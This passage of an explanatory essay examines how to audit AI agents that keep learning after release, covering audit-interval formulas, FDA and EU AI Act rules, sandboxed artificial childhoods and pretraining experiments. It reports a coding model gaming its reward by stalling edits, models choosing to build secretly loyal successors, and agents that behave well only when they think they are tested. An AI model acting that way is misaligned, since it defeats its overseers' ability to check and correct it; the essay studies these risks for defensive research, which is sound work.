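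Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why this might not work. Tiny differences between copies may grow exponentially, as they do in weather. If the difference between two copies doubled every week, measuring their starting states ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks. A learning system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every copy in the sandbox might settle into a harmless pattern while an unusual series of customers led a deployed copy into a harmful one. One bad run would prove that this danger exists, but it could not be ruled out however many runs went well.

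The formula also assumes a constant rate. The frozen assessor in the theory section worked for 30 weeks and failed in week 31, so early audits would have found nothing wrong and later ones would have mattered most.

If the agent starts learning four times as fast and r rises in proportion, the best interval falls from 20 days to 10, so the agent learns twice as much between audits as before. Auditing after a fixed amount of learning would mean an audit every five days, which is right only if the harm from an unnoticed failure also quadruples. This might happen if the agent learned faster because it was serving four times as many customers. When an agent learns faster without doing more work, the best schedule lies between auditing after a fixed number of days and auditing after a fixed amount of learning.

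### Failures that a schedule can't fix

If each audit has an independent 50% chance of catching a failure, the failure goes unnoticed for an average of 1.5T days instead of 0.5T, and the best interval falls to about 12 days. More frequent audits help because a later audit may catch a failure that an earlier one missed.

Repeating the audit more often doesn't help if it always misses the same kind of failure, such as a concept that changes only near an edge that none of the test cases cover. Suppose half of all failures were like this. The auditor would see only the other half, estimate r as 0.005 and conclude that she could audit every 28 days. The agent would look safer than it is, and she would audit it less often as a result. She needs new kinds of test to find the failures she is missing.

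The formula also assumes that harm builds up day by day and stops when somebody notices, but some harm is irreversible. Suppose that an agent whose compassion has failed has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of doing harm that nobody can undo. With an audit every 20 days, the agent would spend about 34 days a year in this condition, and the yearly risk would be about 3%. Daily audits would cut the risk to about 0.2%. Audits limit how long people are exposed to a failure but can't prevent it, so even daily audits might come too late if the agent did the damage on the day its compassion failed.

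Developers can reduce this risk by testing each change before it takes effect and by restricting what the agent can do between audits. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate between checks, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when the system becomes hard to predict. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, an essay from the research group Aether, likewise argues that people should be able to roll back an agent's updates. Rolling back an update doesn't repair anything the agent did while the update was in place.

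The essay also sketches a check that would operate within a single answer. The developer keeps the last version that passed its tests before release and measures how far the learning agent's answer departs from what that version would have written. Once the total departure passes a limit, the old version finishes the answer. The essay leaves open whether this approach is promising. For a social reward, it could fail in the same way as the other distance measures, because the harmful departure can be a small one.

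### Thousands of copies

If 10,000 copies of the agent learned separately and each needed an audit every 20 days, auditors would have to complete 500 audits a day. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. She also imagines half the world's adults having a personal assistant that keeps learning about them. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually even with fewer models.

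Barez uses an example to show why checking only the released version wouldn't be enough. A coding assistant refuses requests that look like hacking, and users occasionally object that they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. Another copy, working for people who never ask about security, might keep refusing as before. Barez concludes that auditors would need continuous access to the learning system, including its current weights and the data it learns from.

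An agent's memory also makes each audit harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a deployed agent may have months of connected memories, in which one event led to another. Evaluators could invent memories for a test copy, but would struggle to reproduce those connections. They could instead test copies of the deployed agents at intervals, which would take a lot of money and computing power.

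When copies of an AI learn separately, the inspection formula can favour having no audits. Suppose an unnoticed failure in a personal assistant does harm worth only 0.04 a day. If the failure rate is 1% a day, an audit that repaired the attachment would keep it working for another 100 days on average. That would prevent harm worth at most 4, which is less than the audit's cost of 8. But if a million assistants failed, together they would do harm worth 40,000 a day.

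Auditors could test a random sample of copies. If 1% of all copies had failed, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would reveal a common problem, but it wouldn't identify the affected copies outside the sample, and it would probably miss a failure that affected only one copy in 100,000.

Tests that need fewer resources could cover more copies. Barez imagines identifying perhaps 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, then checking after every batch of updates that they still work. He admits that the tools for this don't exist yet, and they are hard to build because the features themselves can drift, as the earlier experiments show. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an agent treats equivalent cases alike. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws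 change. An AI that wants approval should likewise respond to the same insult the same way in the morning and the evening. The auditor wouldn't need to know the correct reward, only that the two rewards should match. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

Developers could also avoid the problem by limiting how much some copies learn. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says companies could plausibly keep their most freely learning agents for internal use and release snapshots of them as often as they could test them thoroughly. Auditors would then have far fewer versions to examine. The essay says this restraint probably wouldn't last if open-source developers released more capable agents without such limits.

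### Rules for products that keep learning

Medical-device regulators have a procedure for products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan can include changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning".

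The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It explains how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results the change must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps this structure.

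If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer records it and goes ahead. A significant change will probably need a new application if it isn't in the plan or the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed method. The FDA also counts a failure to meet the agreed performance criteria as a possible departure from the plan. Although the FDA's guidance isn't binding, the law behind it is, and such departures can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device.

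An AI designer could write a similar plan for the agent that serves customers. It might allow the agent to learn about new products and new customers as long as its reward still clearly distinguished satisfaction from a ticked box. If this difference fell below an agreed limit, the agent would stop learning until somebody had repeated the audit. But such a plan works best for a product with a narrow purpose. A manufacturer can list the ways software for examining skin lesions might change, but the designers of a general agent can't list everything it might learn.

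The FDA's rules also include a safeguard against gradual change. Manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Without such a rule, small declines could add up unnoticed. If an agent's developers tested each new version against the one before it and accepted losses of up to 0.5% each time, the agent could lose 38% of its original performance over 96 versions without failing a test.

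The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43, a company must repeat its conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

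Barez argues that current governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. Article 43 of the Act is at least a partial exception, since it expressly allows for learning after release. But the European and American rules both depend on someone predicting the changes, and Barez's coding assistant changed in a way nobody had planned. He suggests requiring a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it moves too far.

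### A new version every five hours

When the tests are automatic, developers can test far more often than regulators do. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of its users. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass tests for significant losses of performance. By Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, this isn't quite continual learning, because the company releases each new version deliberately. But it shows that developers can test every update when all users share one model.

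Composer is also a real example of a model learning to avoid disapproval. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often sensible, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop, and it would have made edits far less often if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward. A full audit of a social reward would take much longer than Cursor's tests, so it couldn't follow the same five-hour cycle.

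### Corrective training between audits

If developers can't audit an agent more often, they may be able to make the attachment of its social rewards fail less often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes daily character training for a learning agent and refers to Jackson and colleagues' method. But Jackson and colleagues don't describe such training. They train Composer on users' reactions, and their results can't show whether daily character training would preserve a model's values.

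For an agent with a social reward, the correction might be meetings with real people, where the assessor could learn from a ground-truth signal. Suppose that daily correction reduced the failure rate from 1% to 0.25%. The best interval between audits would rise from 20 days to 40, and the total cost of audits and unnoticed failures would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 a day, so the correction would be worthwhile if it cost less than the 0.4 a day it saved.

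Developers would have to decide how strongly to hold the agent to its past behaviour. *Beyond Static Models* describes a general training goal for this purpose. Leaving out an optional term for stored examples, training tries to minimise

loss = (failure to meet current preferences) + λ × (departure from earlier approved behaviour)

The agent may lose what the auditors approved if λ is too small, but if λ is too large, the agent will keep its old mistakes and may be unable to improve its concept of a person or an insult.

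Choosing the agent's experiences more carefully could also help. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) starts from a limit on how far a model's alignment may drift during training. Checking the limit directly would take many safety tests, each with a small change to the model's weights, so the paper proposes leaving out the training examples that cause the most drift. Training on the examples that called for moderate changes to the weights left the model's safety about as robust as before. A developer could filter a day's conversations this way before the agent learned from them, though this might remove the rare and upsetting ones that a compassionate agent most needs to learn from.

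Regular correction also affects when an auditor should run her tests. An agent that is corrected every night will be at its best in the morning, and a day's work may have changed it by evening. An auditor who always tests right after the correction could miss a problem that customers encounter every afternoon. She should test at the end of the working day, using situations that the developers have kept out of the corrective training.

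## Can a protected early period settle the question before deployment?

Repeated audits take a lot of work, and an agent can do lasting harm before the next one is due. A designer might try to make the attachment trustworthy before anyone depends on the agent. She could raise it in a simulated or closely supervised world, where she chooses whom it meets and what happens to them. The social reward would attach to the agent's concepts of people while innate detectors supplied plenty of ground truth. She would then audit the attachment, repeat the upbringing if it failed, and freeze or slow the assessor before release.

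The designer could raise a thousand copies of the AI that differ in one respect, replay any day of the early period, and record the assessor's output throughout. Parents can do very little of this with a child. The imprinting experiments give some reason to hope that an early attachment will resist later change, but not that it will be permanent.

### Three versions of an artificial childhood

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jake Cannell (2022) proposes raising agents in "simboxes", simulated worlds they cannot leave. These could range from a text adventure narrated by a language model to a fantasy society with magic in place of technology. The agents start with a selfish drive for empowerment, which roughly means gaining more influence over what happens next. To get along, they have to predict one another, so their world-models come to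 include what other agents want. By the end of childhood, their reward should depend on what those other agents want.

Cannell's way of making the connection resembles Byrnes's innate detectors. A crude built-in circuit computes a rough version of the concept, and the system looks for a learned circuit that is active at the same times. In symbols that are not Cannell's, if p is the crude circuit's output and h_j is the activity of learned circuit j, the system picks

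j* = the j with the highest correlation between p and h_j

Once the crude circuit is matched to a learned one, the reward follows the learned circuit and improves as that circuit does. The match has to happen during a critical window, when the learned circuit exists but is still simple enough to resemble the crude one. As a shortcut that evolution lacked, designers could raise a first generation of agents, find the circuit that models what other agents want, and install a trimmed copy as the crude circuit in the next generation.

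Cannell would judge the agents by their conduct, with panels of people scoring them in situations where their choices matter a great deal to others. In the final exam, an agent that has won supreme power can either give up its own life to revive and empower everybody else, or keep its power and leave them dead. Cannell expects scores to fluctuate during childhood, so he would evaluate many runs. Most of the agents would never leave their simulation, so a pass would mainly be evidence about the design. Another agent of the same design, raised on different experiences, would still need its own audit.

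Developmental AI, which comes closest to a preschool for machines, has a different aim and measures success by competence. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) describes systems that start with a few innate abilities and learn from objects and people, as children do. The first milestone, the "Toddler Barrier", corresponds to a child of about two who doesn't yet speak fluently. Beyond the second, the "Reading Barrier", a system can use online information skilfully and sceptically. In September 2023, Stefik and Price reported that no project had fully reached even the first.

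One of their examples shows why an auditor can't rely on a system's competence alone. A toddler sees his father standing at a closet door with his arms full of parcels, runs over and opens it. To do this, the toddler has to understand what his father wants and why his father is about to fail. But he may have helped out of kindness, for praise, or because he likes opening doors. A system that passed this milestone would have useful concepts of people, but its social reward might still be attached to the wrong ones.

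Byrnes would combine innate social drives with suitable life experience. He thinks a loving human family would probably provide the right experience, but he doubts this is practical. If a brain-like AI learned a thousand times faster than a person, 20 years of experience would take about a week. But if its upbringing needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation alone would take almost seven months, unless several copies talked to different people and pooled what they learned. He suggests the AI might learn mostly from videos that people have labeled to show, for example, which characters deserve admiration.

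Byrnes also sets the most demanding standard for success, requiring the agent to stay aligned after a long time in the real world. Designers control the agent's early training, or "childhood", but it keeps learning from the real world afterwards. As a first approximation, Byrnes would mostly ignore childhood, because people who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them. But he adds that childhood could still matter if an AI does something irreversible, or locks in its childhood desires, before later experience can change them.

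### Does early training leave a lasting mark?

Artificial networks can have something like a sensitive period. In 2017 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported that image classifiers trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones never fully caught up if the blurred stage lasted too long. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting damage of this kind. This shows that early deprivation can permanently limit what a network learns, but a designer needs to know whether a good early lesson survives later ones.

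Experiments with language models come closer to that question. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of this consisted of artificial articles, stories and lectures about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one version of this material and badly in the other.

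The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations. They used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

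| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Very little, after filtering | 31% | 22% |
| The usual mixture plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual mixture plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. This ordinary training didn't remove the effect of the early text. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual mixture.

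The bad examples had no such lasting effect. After the same further training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on the usual mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. The effect of the good examples lasted through training that had other aims, but it gave no protection against emergent misalignment, where the training pushed the other way.

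The effect of the documents' timing is harder to reconcile with the idea of a protected early period. Some models were trained on documents about well-behaved AIs only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, with about a tenth as many documents. After the further training, these models made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on such documents throughout pretraining. Before the further training, the late documents had the larger effect. Bad examples that came only late could also cause a lasting increase in bad choices, unlike those spread throughout pretraining.

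This is somewhat reassuring for a developer, who could add the lessons to an existing model shortly before release. But if late lessons work almost as well as lifelong ones, experience soon after release might also strongly affect the model. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each kind of model only once and tested it with two-option questions.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, they introduced harmful material rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusals. Until then, the models were trained only on harmless text, as a fourth group was throughout. The researchers tested how often harmful requests succeeded after pretraining, after training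 to follow instructions, and after a round of fine-tuning on school mathematics.

With ordinary text generation, the models that had read only harmless text were the least safe after pretraining. Introducing the safety material partway through pretraining worked best at that point and again after instruction training. After the mathematics training, starting 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining worked best. So starting at 20% was among the better choices at every stage. An earlier start also meant more safety material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

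The earlier the safety material began, the more cleanly a linear probe could separate harmful text from harmless text, but the earliest start didn't produce the best behaviour. If agents with a social reward were similar, the early period that gave an auditor the clearest readings might not produce the most durable behaviour.

### Why models revert

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why what a model learns later sometimes fades. When they trained aligned models further, good behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. This tendency, which the researchers call elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

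Their theory treats a model as a compressor of its training data, because predicting text well and storing it compactly are mathematically equivalent. A model of limited size can't fit everything equally well, so new data make it fit the old data worse. Under the theory's assumptions, a small amount of new data changes the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

(size of dataset) × (loss of fit) ≈ the same for every dataset

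If a model had a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little unrelated training would erode its alignment roughly a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

The calculation pools all the data and ignores the order in which the model was trained on them. In this theory, pretraining lasts because it is large, and coming first gives it no extra protection. Later learning could therefore override a short childhood. If an agent had 20 years of simulated childhood and 1,000 copies then pooled what they learned at work, they would gather another 20 years of experience in about a week. The theory covers only small amounts of new data, so it can't be used to predict when the work would outweigh the childhood.

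A frozen assessor wouldn't erode in this way, because new data wouldn't train it, but it could still become outdated if the world-model drifted.

### Charting where later learning could lead

Before freezing any part of an agent, a designer would want to know how the rest might develop. In the sandboxes that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, she could train copies of the agent well past the planned release date and track how each one changes. She could script some of the experiences, let simulated customers react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. The last two options matter because an agent can influence what it learns. If it prefers easy approval, it may look for customers who give it, and a fixed script would never reveal this.

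Evaluators could use many such histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads to a dangerous tendency, and how hard an attacker would have to push a well-behaved agent before it developed one.

The forecasting monitor would be trained on the same histories. Each training example would pair an agent's state and its next experiences with the behaviour that evaluators measured afterwards. If an agent were about to spend a month at a complaints desk, the monitor might predict how well the agent's reward would still distinguish a satisfied customer from a complaint merely marked as resolved. It should also give a probability for each prediction and warn when an agent is becoming harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a small precedent, in which researchers used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation.

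Such forecasts fail if tiny differences grow too fast. In a chaotic system, a small difference d₀ between two copies grows on average as

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. A forecast remains useful until the difference reaches the largest error that the evaluators can accept:

useful time = ln(acceptable error / d₀) / λ

If differences double every week, an initial error of 0.001 reaches 0.1 in under seven weeks. A longer protected period wouldn't extend this time unless it made the agent more stable or easier to measure.

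Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest several remedies, including contractive update rules, which make two copies more alike whenever they have the same experience. If each update leaves at most a fraction c of the difference, then after n updates

d(n) ≤ cⁿ × d₀

A learning rule that shrinks the differences between copies makes forecasting much easier, but it could also erase the effect of a protected early period. If each shared update leaves at most 0.9 of the difference between two copies (c = 0.9), a copy trained carefully in that period and one trained badly would lose at least 99% of their difference over 50 updates. To preserve the effect, the designer would have to exempt the attachment from the rule, for instance by freezing the assessor.

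### A sandbox in which every run ends well

Even a learning system that isn't chaotic can have more than one stable state. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple network that stores several patterns. If it starts near one pattern, it settles there, and we learn nothing about the others by watching it.

A small invented model shows how this could happen to an attachment. Let x be the share of an approval reward that depends on a ticked box instead of the customer's satisfaction. While x is low, most experience corrects it. Once x is high enough, the agent seeks out work with boxes to tick, which increases x further. Suppose that each week's learning changes x by

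Δx = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

x shrinks towards 0 when it is below 0.4 and grows towards 1 when it is above 0.4. If every copy in the sandbox starts at 0.1 and unusual customers never push x beyond 0.3, every sandbox run will end well, with x falling back towards 0. But a deployed copy that met a more unusual series of customers and reached 0.41 would end with a reward that depended almost entirely on the box.

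Near the boundary, a forecast would need very precise measurements. A copy that starts at 0.39 and another that starts at 0.41 are still only 0.06 apart after five weeks. After 20 weeks, one is at about 0.05 and the other at about 0.95. Freezing the assessor would prevent this change, but the agent's desires could split in a similar way if the agent kept learning.

Adding more sandbox runs can still leave failures undetected. Suppose that one deployed copy in 10,000 eventually goes wrong, and that the sandbox reproduces real life perfectly. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of finding no failures. If the company then released 100,000 copies, about ten would go wrong. If the sandbox left out the experience that causes the failure, even a million runs could all end well.

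Attackers make this worse because they can search for the rare experiences that an ordinary sample misses. Customers can also unintentionally reinforce a bad state by rewarding the behaviour that goes with it. Proving that no other stable state exists would require knowing every state the agent could reach.

A designer can learn more by trying to break the attachment. In the invented model, she could set x to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 by hand and let the copies keep learning. Only the first would recover, so she would find in three runs a danger that had not shown up in thousands of gentle ones. In a real agent, she would have to guess which of very many quantities to disturb.

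### Concepts that come after childhood

The agent may need concepts that it couldn't have learned in the sandbox. An agent raised among simulated villagers might attach its compassion to faces and voices, then work for customers it knows only as text. Byrnes points out in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that language models seem to handle strange moral cases well because their training data includes so much science fiction. He thinks truly new situations will still arise, just as today's world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian. Judging a new technology also requires a view of the world it would create, which may call for different concepts.

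The best reply is Cannell's design, in which the reward attaches to a simple model of other agents and follows that model as it improves, so the attachment doesn't have to cover every future case in advance. He would probably approximate what others want by their empowerment, which doesn't depend on any particular technology. An agent that learned about telephones could then extend its existing concept of a person to the voice on the line.

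This works if the old concept grows, but not if the agent replaces it with a new one that the frozen assessor never learned to read. The designer could test which happens by leaving telephones out of the simulated childhood, freezing the assessor, and then introducing them. If the agent's compassion extended to people on the phone, she could repeat the test with letters, masks and recordings. The results would show how well the attachment extends to novelties she had thought of, which may be easier cases than the ones she hadn't.

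### An agent that suspects a test

An agent that knows it is in a sandbox could behave well until its release. Cannell's main defence is to keep his agents ignorant by raising them in low-tech worlds without the concepts of a computer or a simulation. They would also never receive the judges' scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. He worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward good conduct after death has a selfish reason to be kind, which spoils the test just as knowing about the judges would. Cannell would therefore design worlds without such beliefs, or with divine rules that have little to do with kindness, though he admits that human societies have tended to develop beliefs in an afterlife and divine judgement.

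An agent also can't easily stay ignorant while doing useful work. A customer-service agent needs to know about computers, and once it does, the results from its village childhood may no longer apply. Developers can remove a topic from training data on a large scale. Tice and colleagues filtered out 9.3% of their main pretraining documents to remove most discussion of AI, but the filtered models still had a basic knowledge of AI. A village may also contain nothing valuable enough to tempt a selfish agent into betraying anybody.

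A fixed social reward allows a better reply, because the auditor can read the assessor's output directly when the agent sees somebody get hurt, instead of relying on the agent's conduct. An agent that suspects a test can choose a kind action, but it may have much less control over whether the sight triggers its compassion. The auditor would also need to check what the agent is attending to, because it could still learn to direct its attention so that the assessor gives the expected output.

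The reply is weaker for an agent that wants approval. Such an agent has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks somebody is watching, including when it suspects a test. It could therefore behave well in the sandbox and badly in private. The auditor would need some situations in which the agent had good reason to believe it was alone.

### Freezing a mistake

Freezing what the agent's social rewards are attached to also preserves any fault the audit missed. If the designer froze the agent's desires too, those desires couldn't shift to match the reward's mistakes, but any wrong desire the agent had already learned would be permanent.

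A defender of the proposal could answer that the designer freezes the attachment only after testing it, and can discard any agent that fails. Suppose that 20% of childhoods produce a faulty attachment and the audit catches 95% of the faults. If it never rejects a sound attachment, about 1.2% of the agents that pass will be faulty. That is a large improvement on 20%, but its value depends on how the company produces the agents it releases. If it releases 10,000 agents that it raised separately, about 120 of them will be faulty. If it raises one agent and copies it 10,000 times, there is a 1.2% chance that every copy has the same fault.

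If a company copies one agent, auditors can concentrate all their effort on a single childhood. Raising agents separately limits how many of them share a mistake, but it makes the audits shallower or much more expensive. The company could compromise by raising perhaps ten agents, auditing each thoroughly and releasing 1,000 copies of each. Disagreements among the ten might also expose faults that no single audit would reveal.

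The designer could slow the assessor's learning instead of freezing it. If she cut the learning rate to a tenth, a year of misleading ticked boxes would do about as much damage as five weeks at the old rate. Good corrections would slow down equally, so a fault that real encounters could have repaired in a month would take most of a year to repair.

The designer could also make the freeze reversible. Just as hormones can reopen a chick's sensitive period, she could switch the assessor's learning back on in a supervised setting with plenty of ground truth, then repeat the audit before freezing the assessor again. This would repair some mistakes without exposing the assessor to everything that happens during deployment. She would still need to keep testing the agent after its release to find out whether something was wrong.
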